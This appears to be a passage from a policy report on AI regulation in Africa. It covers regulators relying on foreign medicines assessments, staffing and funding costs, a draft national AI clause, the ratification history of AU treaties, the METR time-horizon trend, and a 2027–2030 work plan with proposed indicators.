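2. It checks that the tablet is the same one, with the same ingredients, strength and factory.
3. It reviews only what differs locally, such as whether the tablet survives Zambian heat and whether the leaflet suits Zambian patients.
4. It decides whether to approve the tablet and records its reasons.
5. It collects reports of side effects after the tablet goes on sale.

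The second step protects patients from a cheaper version that the European agency never saw. Zambia's few reviewers add the most at the third step, because they don't spend months repeating the clinical trial analysis. WHO runs a similar procedure for medicines it has assessed itself and aims for a national decision within 90 days.

Reliance can be very fast. In November 2018 the European agency gave a positive opinion on fexinidazole, a tablet for sleeping sickness, under a procedure for medicines used mainly outside Europe. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which had most of the world's cases, approved it the following month. Congolese and Ugandan experts had taken part in the European assessment, so their governments did not have to rely entirely on outsiders' work.

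Neighbouring countries can also pool their own reviews. Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began assessing medicines together in 2013, and most of southern Africa later joined. Reviewers from different countries examine an application and agree on a recommendation, and each country then makes its own legal decision.

### The African Medicines Agency

The African Medicines Agency shows how long a continental body can take to set up. AU leaders adopted its treaty in February 2019, and it took effect in November 2021, after fifteen states had ratified it. The AU chose Rwanda as host in 2022. The agency got its first director-general, Delese Mimi Darko of Ghana, in mid-2025, more than six years after the treaty was adopted. About thirty states had ratified it by then.

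The agency built on an African programme to harmonise medicines regulation that had been running since 2009. It is too early to judge whether the agency brings medicines to patients sooner. But its design is useful, because the agency coordinates and advises while national regulators keep the power to approve or withdraw a medicine. An AI body with the same division of work would not need to persuade 55 parliaments to give up their powers. The example of the four southern African countries is more encouraging on speed, and an AI version could begin with a signed agreement between a few regulators.

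The comparison with AI is imperfect. An approved tablet keeps the same ingredients, and a laboratory can check them, but a supplier can change an AI model overnight, and a local tester may have no way to confirm that it is the version a foreign institute examined. An AI regulator would therefore have to repeat the second step throughout the product's life or make the supplier report every change.

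AI regulators also have much less foreign work to rely on than medicines regulators do. A medicines agency sees the full trial data, can refuse approval and issues a formal decision. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't certify models as safe, so an office in Accra that relies on its findings may be treating them as an approval the institute never gave.

Relying on another regulator's assessment will save less money for health chatbots than medicines regulators' experience suggests. Local checks are usually the smaller part of assessing a medicine such as a malaria tablet, which works in roughly the same way in a French patient and a Zambian one. They are most of the work for a health chatbot, because it needs testing in each local language.

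### Five specialists in every state, or one shared team

A full team in each country might have a lawyer, an engineer, a tester, an investigator and somebody from medicine or finance. Five people in each of 55 states make 275 posts. A shared team of 40, with one contact person in each state, makes 95:

5 × 55 = 275, and 40 + (1 × 55) = 95

The salary estimate for the shared team is based on what the AU pays its own staff. Its vacancy notices in recent years advertised a basic salary of about $37,500 for a mid-level professional, plus a 46% post adjustment and a housing allowance of over $20,000, for a total of roughly $80,000. For national officials, the table keeps the $40,000 assumed earlier for an incident desk, since public pay varies widely between African countries. The last row uses the top British tester's salary of about $195,000.

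| Design | Posts | Yearly pay per person | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five specialists in every state | 275 | $40,000 | $11.0 million |
| Shared team and national contacts | 95 | $80,000 in the team; $40,000 for contacts | $5.4 million |
| The same, with top British pay for the team | 95 | $195,000 in the team; $40,000 for contacts | $10.0 million |

The shared team could pay all 40 specialists as much as Britain's best-paid testers and still cost less than 275 national officials. Each state's share of the $5.4 million is about $98,000, compared with $200,000 for its own five people. The 275 posts would be cheaper if officials cost less than about $14,500 a year each. Some governments pay that little, but engineers who can challenge a model supplier about its logs will rarely accept such salaries.

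Pooling saves money largely by providing fewer staff hours. At 1,500 working hours a year each, five national staff provide 7,500 hours. With pooling, each state gets about 2,590 hours, roughly a third as much. Its contact person provides 1,500 of those, and the other 1,090 are an equal share of the shared team's 60,000. Larger markets such as Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt would also generate most of the cases and could take most of the team's time. Reserving 500 hours for each of the 55 states would use 27,500 of the team's hours and leave the rest for the most urgent cases.

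Like a continental incident desk, the team would lack national legal powers and many of the languages it needs. The contact person in each country would have to sign the order, collect the evidence and appear in court, and if that person resigned, the country would lose its whole AI staff. A specialist who works in Malawi learns how Malawian clinics use a chatbot, which is difficult to learn from another country.

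For small states, the shared team still looks like the better choice, because most would never fill five specialist posts. Having two contacts in each state would be much safer than having one, but would raise total pay from $5.4 million to $7.6 million. The larger markets can afford their own teams and should lend people to the shared one.

### Who pays

The Kenyan bill would fund its Commissioner from parliament's budget, grants, donations and any money the office receives in its work, and later regulations could add fees. Latif calls this "entirely inadequate", comparing the office's long list of tasks with the billions of shillings that the Central Bank spends each year. Kenya's wider AI strategy would need at least 152 billion shillings by 2030, half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. That is almost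 $1.2 billion at the exchange rate implied by Onyango's figures. A national unit of five people, at $40,000 each per year, would cost $1 million over five years, less than a thousandth of that amount.

**Budget lines** suit a regulator's permanent staff because the money doesn't depend on the firms the regulator inspects. But they expose the regulator to pressure from the government. For example, a ministry that uses a faulty system to decide on benefits could quietly cut the budget of the office investigating it. Parliament can make this harder by approving funding three years at a time and requiring the treasury to publish any cut and the reasons for it.

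Fees make suppliers pay for their own supervision. The European Medicines Agency gets most of its income from them. However, a regulator that depends on fees may come to treat applicants as customers it doesn't want to lose. Its income also varies with the number of suppliers. If 100 suppliers each pay $1,000 a year and 40 leave, the office loses $40,000, which is one of its five salaries. Fees should be fixed in advance and payable whatever the regulator decides. They work best for costs that also vary with the number of suppliers, such as retests. Fines should go to the treasury, because an office that keeps them has a reason to pursue the richest firm instead of the most dangerous product.

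Donors can pay for a laboratory or a year's training when a finance ministry won't. But grants end, and a donor may care more about election deepfakes than about loan applications. The Kenyan bill would let the Commissioner accept gifts and does not exclude those from companies the office regulates. A ban on gifts of money, staff or computing power from these companies would fix this. Grants from other sources should be made public and should not pay for anyone who decides cases.

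### A draft clause

This clause answers the seven questions for a national regulator. It puts the AI unit inside the data protection authority. A country that chooses another host needs to change only the clause's first paragraph.

1. The data protection authority acts as the Office and sets up an AI unit. The health regulator and the central bank may use the same powers for products in their own fields. The three bodies publish an agreement on who leads each kind of case.
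2. The powers cover AI systems that advise patients or sort them by urgency, help decide on loans, jobs or benefits, or help direct the police. They apply to every firm that supplies or resells such a system in the country and to every organisation that uses one in its work.
3. The Office may demand records, test a system with or without notice, order its correction, suspension or withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 2% of annual revenue in the country. It may rely on a foreign assessment if it has the full report and has checked that the version is the same. The decision remains its own.
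4. These powers start on 1 January 2028. Firms answer a demand within ten working days, or within 24 hours if somebody may still be at risk. An urgent suspension lasts up to 30 days unless the Office confirms it after hearing the firm.
5. The Office publishes its orders and sends parliament a yearly report on cases, delays, vacant posts and income from each source.
6. If a foreign supplier ignores an order, the Office may direct resellers and public bodies to stop providing the system. Any firm may appeal to a court, but the order stands unless the court suspends it.
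7. Parliament funds five posts for three years at a time. Suppliers pay a fixed yearly fee towards testing, and fines go to the treasury. The Office may not accept money, staff or services from a firm it regulates.

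## Turning the strategy into binding duties on a timetable

The draft clauses contain start dates such as 1 January 2028, but they bind nobody until a body with the legal power to make them binding adopts them. The AU strategy leaves adoption mostly to member states. The possible routes differ mainly in how many governments have to agree.

| Route | Who has to agree | Whom it binds | African example |
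|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement rule | One ministry | Public bodies, and suppliers through their contracts | A finance ministry's standard contract terms |
| National law | One parliament | Everyone in the country | Kenya's Data Protection Act, 2019 |
| Model law | The AU, then each parliament separately | Nobody until a parliament passes it | AU model law on medical products, 2016 |
| Rule of a regional economic community | The community's ministers or heads of state | Member states, and sometimes firms directly | West African act on personal data, 2010 |
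| Trade protocol | AU leaders, then 22 states that ratify | States that ratify | Protocol on Digital Trade, 2024 |
| Treaty | AU leaders, then often 15 states that ratify | States that ratify | Malabo Convention, 2014 |

Regional economic communities are groups of neighbouring states with their own treaties. The East African Community's Council of Ministers can issue regulations and directives that bind its members, and it had a draft AI strategy before it in November 2026, according to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026). That strategy would be no more binding than the AU's, so ministers would need to follow it with a directive. Issuing a directive would still be easier than changing one of the community's protocols. allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Kenya was completing its ratification of an amendment to a single article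 on customs.

Countries can take years to implement even a binding regional rule. In 2010, the West African bloc ECOWAS required its members to protect personal data, but Nigeria, its largest member, had no comprehensive data protection statute until 2023.

The African Continental Free Trade Area's Protocol on Digital Trade seems a good place for member states to agree to accept each other's AI certificates, because it covers digital products whether they count as goods or services. But trade rules also restrict governments. One of the protocol's annexes deals with the reasons for which a state may demand source code, so a drafter should read it before giving a regulator the power to demand a supplier's records.

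### The Malabo Convention took nine years

The AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data is the closest precedent for an African AI treaty. Diplo's *The Malabo Convention* (2024) traces it to a 2009 declaration and a 2011 first draft. The later dates come from the African Union's official status list (2024).

| Date | Event | Ratifications deposited so far |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2014 | AU leaders adopt the convention | 0 |
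| 28 January 2015 | Benin is the first state to sign | 0 |
| 16 August 2016 | Senegal deposits the first ratification | 1 |
| End of 2018 | | 3 |
| End of 2020 | | 9 |
| 9 May 2023 | Mauritania deposits the fifteenth | 15 |
| 8 June 2023 | The convention enters into force | 15 |
| 15 February 2024 | São Tomé and Príncipe deposits the sixteenth | 16 |

Signing a treaty usually only signals an intention to ratify it. Thirteen of the 21 states that had signed the convention by July 2024 had not ratified it. Mauritania, whose ratification brought the convention into force, had signed it more than eight years earlier. Cape Verde ratified in November 2020 but took almost fifteen months to deposit its ratification document.

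The convention's structure probably slowed its adoption. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) attributes the delay to the decision to combine electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in one treaty, when African countries generally pass separate laws on cybersecurity and data protection. A government that objected to one part had to reject all three. An AI treaty that covered testing, incident reports, weapons and children's safety would have the same problem.

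EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force* reports that the largest states had not ratified the Malabo Convention when it took effect, listing Egypt, Algeria, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and Ethiopia. Kenya's cabinet has since approved accession, according to the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Kenya Undertakes Stakeholder Consultations on Accession to the Malabo Convention*. Most AU members are still not bound by the convention. Chatham House counted 16 ratifications in October 2025, and the Youth Democracy Cohort gives 20 for 2026.

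The effect of ratification also varies by country. In Kenya, a ratified treaty becomes part of national law, according to *Treaties Ratified by the Republic of Kenya* (Ministry of Foreign and Diaspora Affairs, 2025). In Nigeria, it does so only after parliament passes a separate act. Either country would normally still need a statute to staff an office and set fines.

By August 2025, 36 African countries had data protection laws, more than twice as many as had ratified the convention. This suggests that parliaments are more willing to pass their own laws than to join a treaty, which is a reason to prefer a model law. Drafting the convention may still have been useful, since some countries may have borrowed from its text.

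Other AU treaties have had mixed results. The African Medicines Agency treaty entered into force in under three years, but the protocol on the right to a nationality, adopted in February 2024, had no ratifications as of September 2026, according to GLOBALCIT. Smaller groups of countries have an easier task because fewer parliaments have to ratify. The revised treaty of IGAD, a community in the Horn of Africa, needed ratification by only five of its eight members and reached that number in January 2026 (The Standard's *Somalia becomes fifth nation to ratify revised IGAD Treaty*).

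The AU can also create a continental body without ratification. Its leaders approved the statute of the Africa Centres for Disease Control in January 2016, and the centres opened a year later. TechTrendsKE's *There Is Momentum for an African AI Authority* reports that in Lomé in October 2025, former prime minister Lassina Zerbo called for a continental AI agency. That agency could start the same way. It could test and advise, but it would need national laws or a treaty before it could give orders to a company. If a treaty took as long as the Malabo Convention, one first drafted in 2027 would take effect in 2039.

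### What other regions can bind

Even the EU's AI Act, which applies directly in member states, took more than three years to go from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. It also depended on national governments to appoint enforcers, and most were late. African Arguments' *Africa's AI Governance Gap* concludes that legislation needs institutions with clear decision pathways and defined response times. But because the Act has direct legal force, the EU did not have to wait for 27 ratifications, and the AI Office gained a power to fine that a voluntary text could not have given it.

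The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) chose voluntary guidance. Its digital ministers endorsed a guide on AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and added one on generative AI in January 2025. The guides give companies a common vocabulary and a method for assessing risks, but nobody can penalise a company for ignoring them. Among member states, Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, while Singapore has relied mainly on voluntary frameworks and testing tools. ASEAN can also make binding agreements, and its members began negotiating one on the digital economy in 2023.

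About twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed on the Santiago Declaration in October 2023, and a second meeting, in Montevideo a year later, added a roadmap for joint work. These texts kept officials meeting and gave them shared priorities. They are harder to credit with any law, because Peru passed its AI law three months before the Santiago meeting, and the bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 also predates that meeting.

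The AU strategy has about the same legal force as the Southeast Asian guides and the Latin American declarations. In all three regions, binding duties have come from national parliaments, and the regional texts have at most made their work easier. The AU could help parliaments more by supplying finished clauses they can copy, rather than principles from which they still have to draft a law.

### Where the AU's own schedule stands

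The African Union divided its strategy into two phases. The first, in 2025 and 2026, was for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising, training, an AI advisory board and centres of excellence. A review follows in 2027. The second phase starts in 2028 and allows three years for "core projects and actions".

National strategies have made the most progress. Ugwumba (2026) reports that Ghana's cabinet approved one in February 2026 and that Zimbabwe launched one in March. In November, Zimbabwe's cabinet approved an accompanying charter of ethical principles (Whitehead's *Zimbabwe's Cabinet Approves National AI Charter*, 2026), and at the end of that month Gabon was finalising its strategy (Whitehead's *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030*, 2026).

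Institutions are further behind. In April 2026 Tombe and Kilungu found that the independent oversight bodies the strategy calls for did not yet exist. Kenya's task force and Zambia's council, for example, are government bodies with limited mandates. The strategy also promised to track progress with an index of each country's readiness for AI, but in May 2026 the African Union entry in the OECD's policy database still described the index as planned.

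By April 2025 the AU was describing its help to member states as part of a five-year implementation plan (Future Media News, 2025). It has also worked on partnerships, and in February 2026 its Commission signed a memorandum with Google that refers to the strategy (CIO Africa's *AUC Signs Partnership With Google To Advance Africa's AI & Digital Capacity*). Ugwumba argues that organising AI governance around "development" lets companies help write the rules that will govern them. This worry is reasonable, although the memorandum does not show that Google has written any rule. The 2027 review should therefore publish every company's comments on its draft.

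### How far AI moves between reviews

A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months on the evaluator METR's tasks, most of which involve software. The number of doublings between two reviews is the number of months divided by 3.6:

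60 ÷ 3.6 = 16.7 doublings in five years, and 2^16.7 ≈ 100,000

The last column uses a slower rate, the doubling time of around seven months that METR (2026) estimated for the whole period from 2019 to 2025.

| Time between reviews | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in task length | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3 times | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | 10 times | 3 times |
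| 3 years (adoption in July 2024 to a review in July 2027) | 10 | 1,000 times | 35 times |
| 5 years | 16.7 | 100,000 times | 380 times |

The five-year figure is not a forecast. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives 2.7 million hours, or 1,800 years of one person's work at 1,500 hours a year, and nobody could test a model on tasks that long. The trend is also a poor guide to some kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. A longer time horizon in programming also does not make a chatbot's advice on painkillers proportionately better or more dangerous.

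The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3. A drafter can therefore use the trend to decide how often to review a rule, but should not write a particular time horizon into law.

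Even at the slower rate, models change so much in five years that a rule based on their abilities would no longer be accurate. For example, the Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, so legislators had to add one during the negotiations.

### What belongs in the fixed text and what in an annex

A provision belongs in the fixed text if it would still make sense after models had improved a thousandfold. For example, a hospital should report a death linked to a model's advice, whichever model gave it. Provisions on the regulator's powers, protection for people who report, the source of funding, the right to appeal and fines set as a share of revenue also meet this test. These provisions also affect people's rights, so parliament should decide them.

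Annexes should hold the details that depend on current models or methods, such as compute thresholds, test methods, the number of questions, pass marks, reporting forms and named editions of standards. The EU used this approach for its compute threshold, which the Commission can change without a new law. The AI Act's start dates were in the main text, so postponing them took an amending regulation.

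It is harder to decide whether the list of covered uses belongs in the law or in an annex, because new uses appear every year but firms need to know whether they could be fined. A good compromise is to put the main uses, such as medical advice and lending, in the law and let an annex add others after notice, but never remove any that the law lists.

Annexes have their own risks. Officials can change them with little publicity, which makes them attractive to lobbyists, and frequent changes are expensive for small firms. A clause like this one would limit both problems:

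"The minister may change an annex after publishing the proposed text, the reasons and the names of everyone who asked for the change, and allowing 60 days for comments. An urgent change takes effect at once but lapses after six months. Parliament may cancel any change. The Office reviews the annex on general-purpose models every six months and the others every year. An annex stays in force even if its review is late."

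Time horizon can change roughly threefold in six months and tenfold in a year. Few small countries can carry out such reviews alone, so a continental team could draft the updates for each minister to accept or reject. The last sentence of the clause prevents a missed review from leaving the country without rules.

### An order of work for 2027 to 2030

The steps below start with work that existing law allows, because this work protects patients soonest and produces the figures a finance ministry will want before it pays for more.

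| When | Work | What it needs | Why then |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2027 | Issue the procurement rule; list the AI systems that public bodies use; open one address for voluntary incident reports; request the posts | No new law | A contract signed without safety terms may run for years |
| July–December 2027 | Hire and train staff; write local test questions; rehearse an urgent warning with a hospital and a reseller; take the bill through parliament | Staff first | Nurses may not report a second time if nobody answers the first |
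| 2028 | Start the duties to test and report; use the powers to demand records and suspend products | Statute, for private firms, fines and protection in court | The staff are in place, and a year of voluntary reports has shown what to expect |
| 2029 | Start requiring certificates; accept those of other African states | Procurement rule and a published test method | Suppliers need time to prepare after the method appears |
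| 2030 | Commission an outside review; repair or repeal what has failed | Two years of results | Parliament can act before the next strategy begins |

The hardest choice is whether to hire people before the law exists. Finance ministries dislike paying for an office without a mandate, and many will refuse to fund all five posts in 2027. Two people on loan from an existing regulator could run the voluntary desk and write the first tests. If the law came first, companies could be required to report to an office with no staff. Kenya went a year without a data protection commissioner after its Data Protection Act took effect.

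Twelve months is also very little time to pass a law. Kenya's AI bill, published in February 2026, was still before the Senate in December. If the statute is late, only the duties that depend on it should be delayed. The finance ministry can still require its own suppliers to test products and report failures from 1 January 2028.

The AU can also act before its second phase begins. It can use the 2027 review to publish model contract terms and a short model law, set a date for the safety conference, and either choose the centre of excellence or drop the idea. An AI treaty should come last, if at all, and should cover only what national laws cannot achieve, such as gathering evidence across borders.

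### Indicators that are hard to meet on paper

In June 2026 the head of the AU Commission argued that people would judge Agenda 2063, the AU's long-term development programme, by its delivery rather than the quality of its plans (African Union's *AUC Chairperson underscored that Africa's Agenda 2063 "Decade of Acceleration"*, 2026). The AI strategy needs indicators that measure delivery separately from planning.

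The number of national strategies is not a reliable measure of progress. Ugwumba lists Kenya among the countries that have adopted one, while Tombe and Kilungu, writing in the same year, list it as still in progress. A worse problem is that an index of published policies would count a flawed draft as progress until it was withdrawn. Archer reports in *Africa's AI Momentum Is Real. The Governance Beneath It Is Not* that South Africa's government published a draft AI policy for comment on 10 April 2026 and withdrew it on 27 April because its reference list included academic articles that did not exist.

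| Weak indicator | How to meet it on paper | Better indicator |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy exists | Publish one without dates or a budget | Share of provisions in operation by their start date |
| Officials trained | Hold a one-hour webinar | Share of funded posts filled, averaged over the year |
| Models tested | Test ten versions of one cheap model in English | Share of AI products in public use tested in every language of use in the past year |
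| Incident portal open | Let nobody read the reports | Days from the first report to the first warning |
| Cases closed | Close them without finding a cause | Share of serious cases in which a retest confirmed the correction |

Even the better indicators need careful definitions. Suppose an office has five funded posts, keeps three of them filled all year and fills the other two at the start of December. On 31 December it can report that every post is filled. Over the whole year, its posts were filled for 38 of a possible 60 months, or 63%.

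Averages can hide long delays too. If an office sends nine warnings after one day and a tenth after 60 days, the median delay is one day and the mean is 6.9. Patients in the tenth case waited two months, so the office should publish its longest delay as well as the median. It should measure each delay from the first contact by anyone, including a nurse's telephone call, because otherwise it can make the published delay shorter by registering reports late.

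The indicator for testing depends on knowing how many products public bodies use. A ministry that has tested 10 products has done well if public bodies use 12, but poorly if they use 80. The list of systems in the first row of the work plan gives this number, and auditors can check it against payments to software suppliers.

Modern Diplomacy's *Africa's AI crossroads* (2025) proposes mandatory annual reports on algorithmic audits, data protection incidents and compliance actions. The indicators would fit well in these reports, provided that the national audit office checks a sample of the figures each year. Governments should not set a target for fewer incident reports, because the easiest way to meet it is to discourage reporting.
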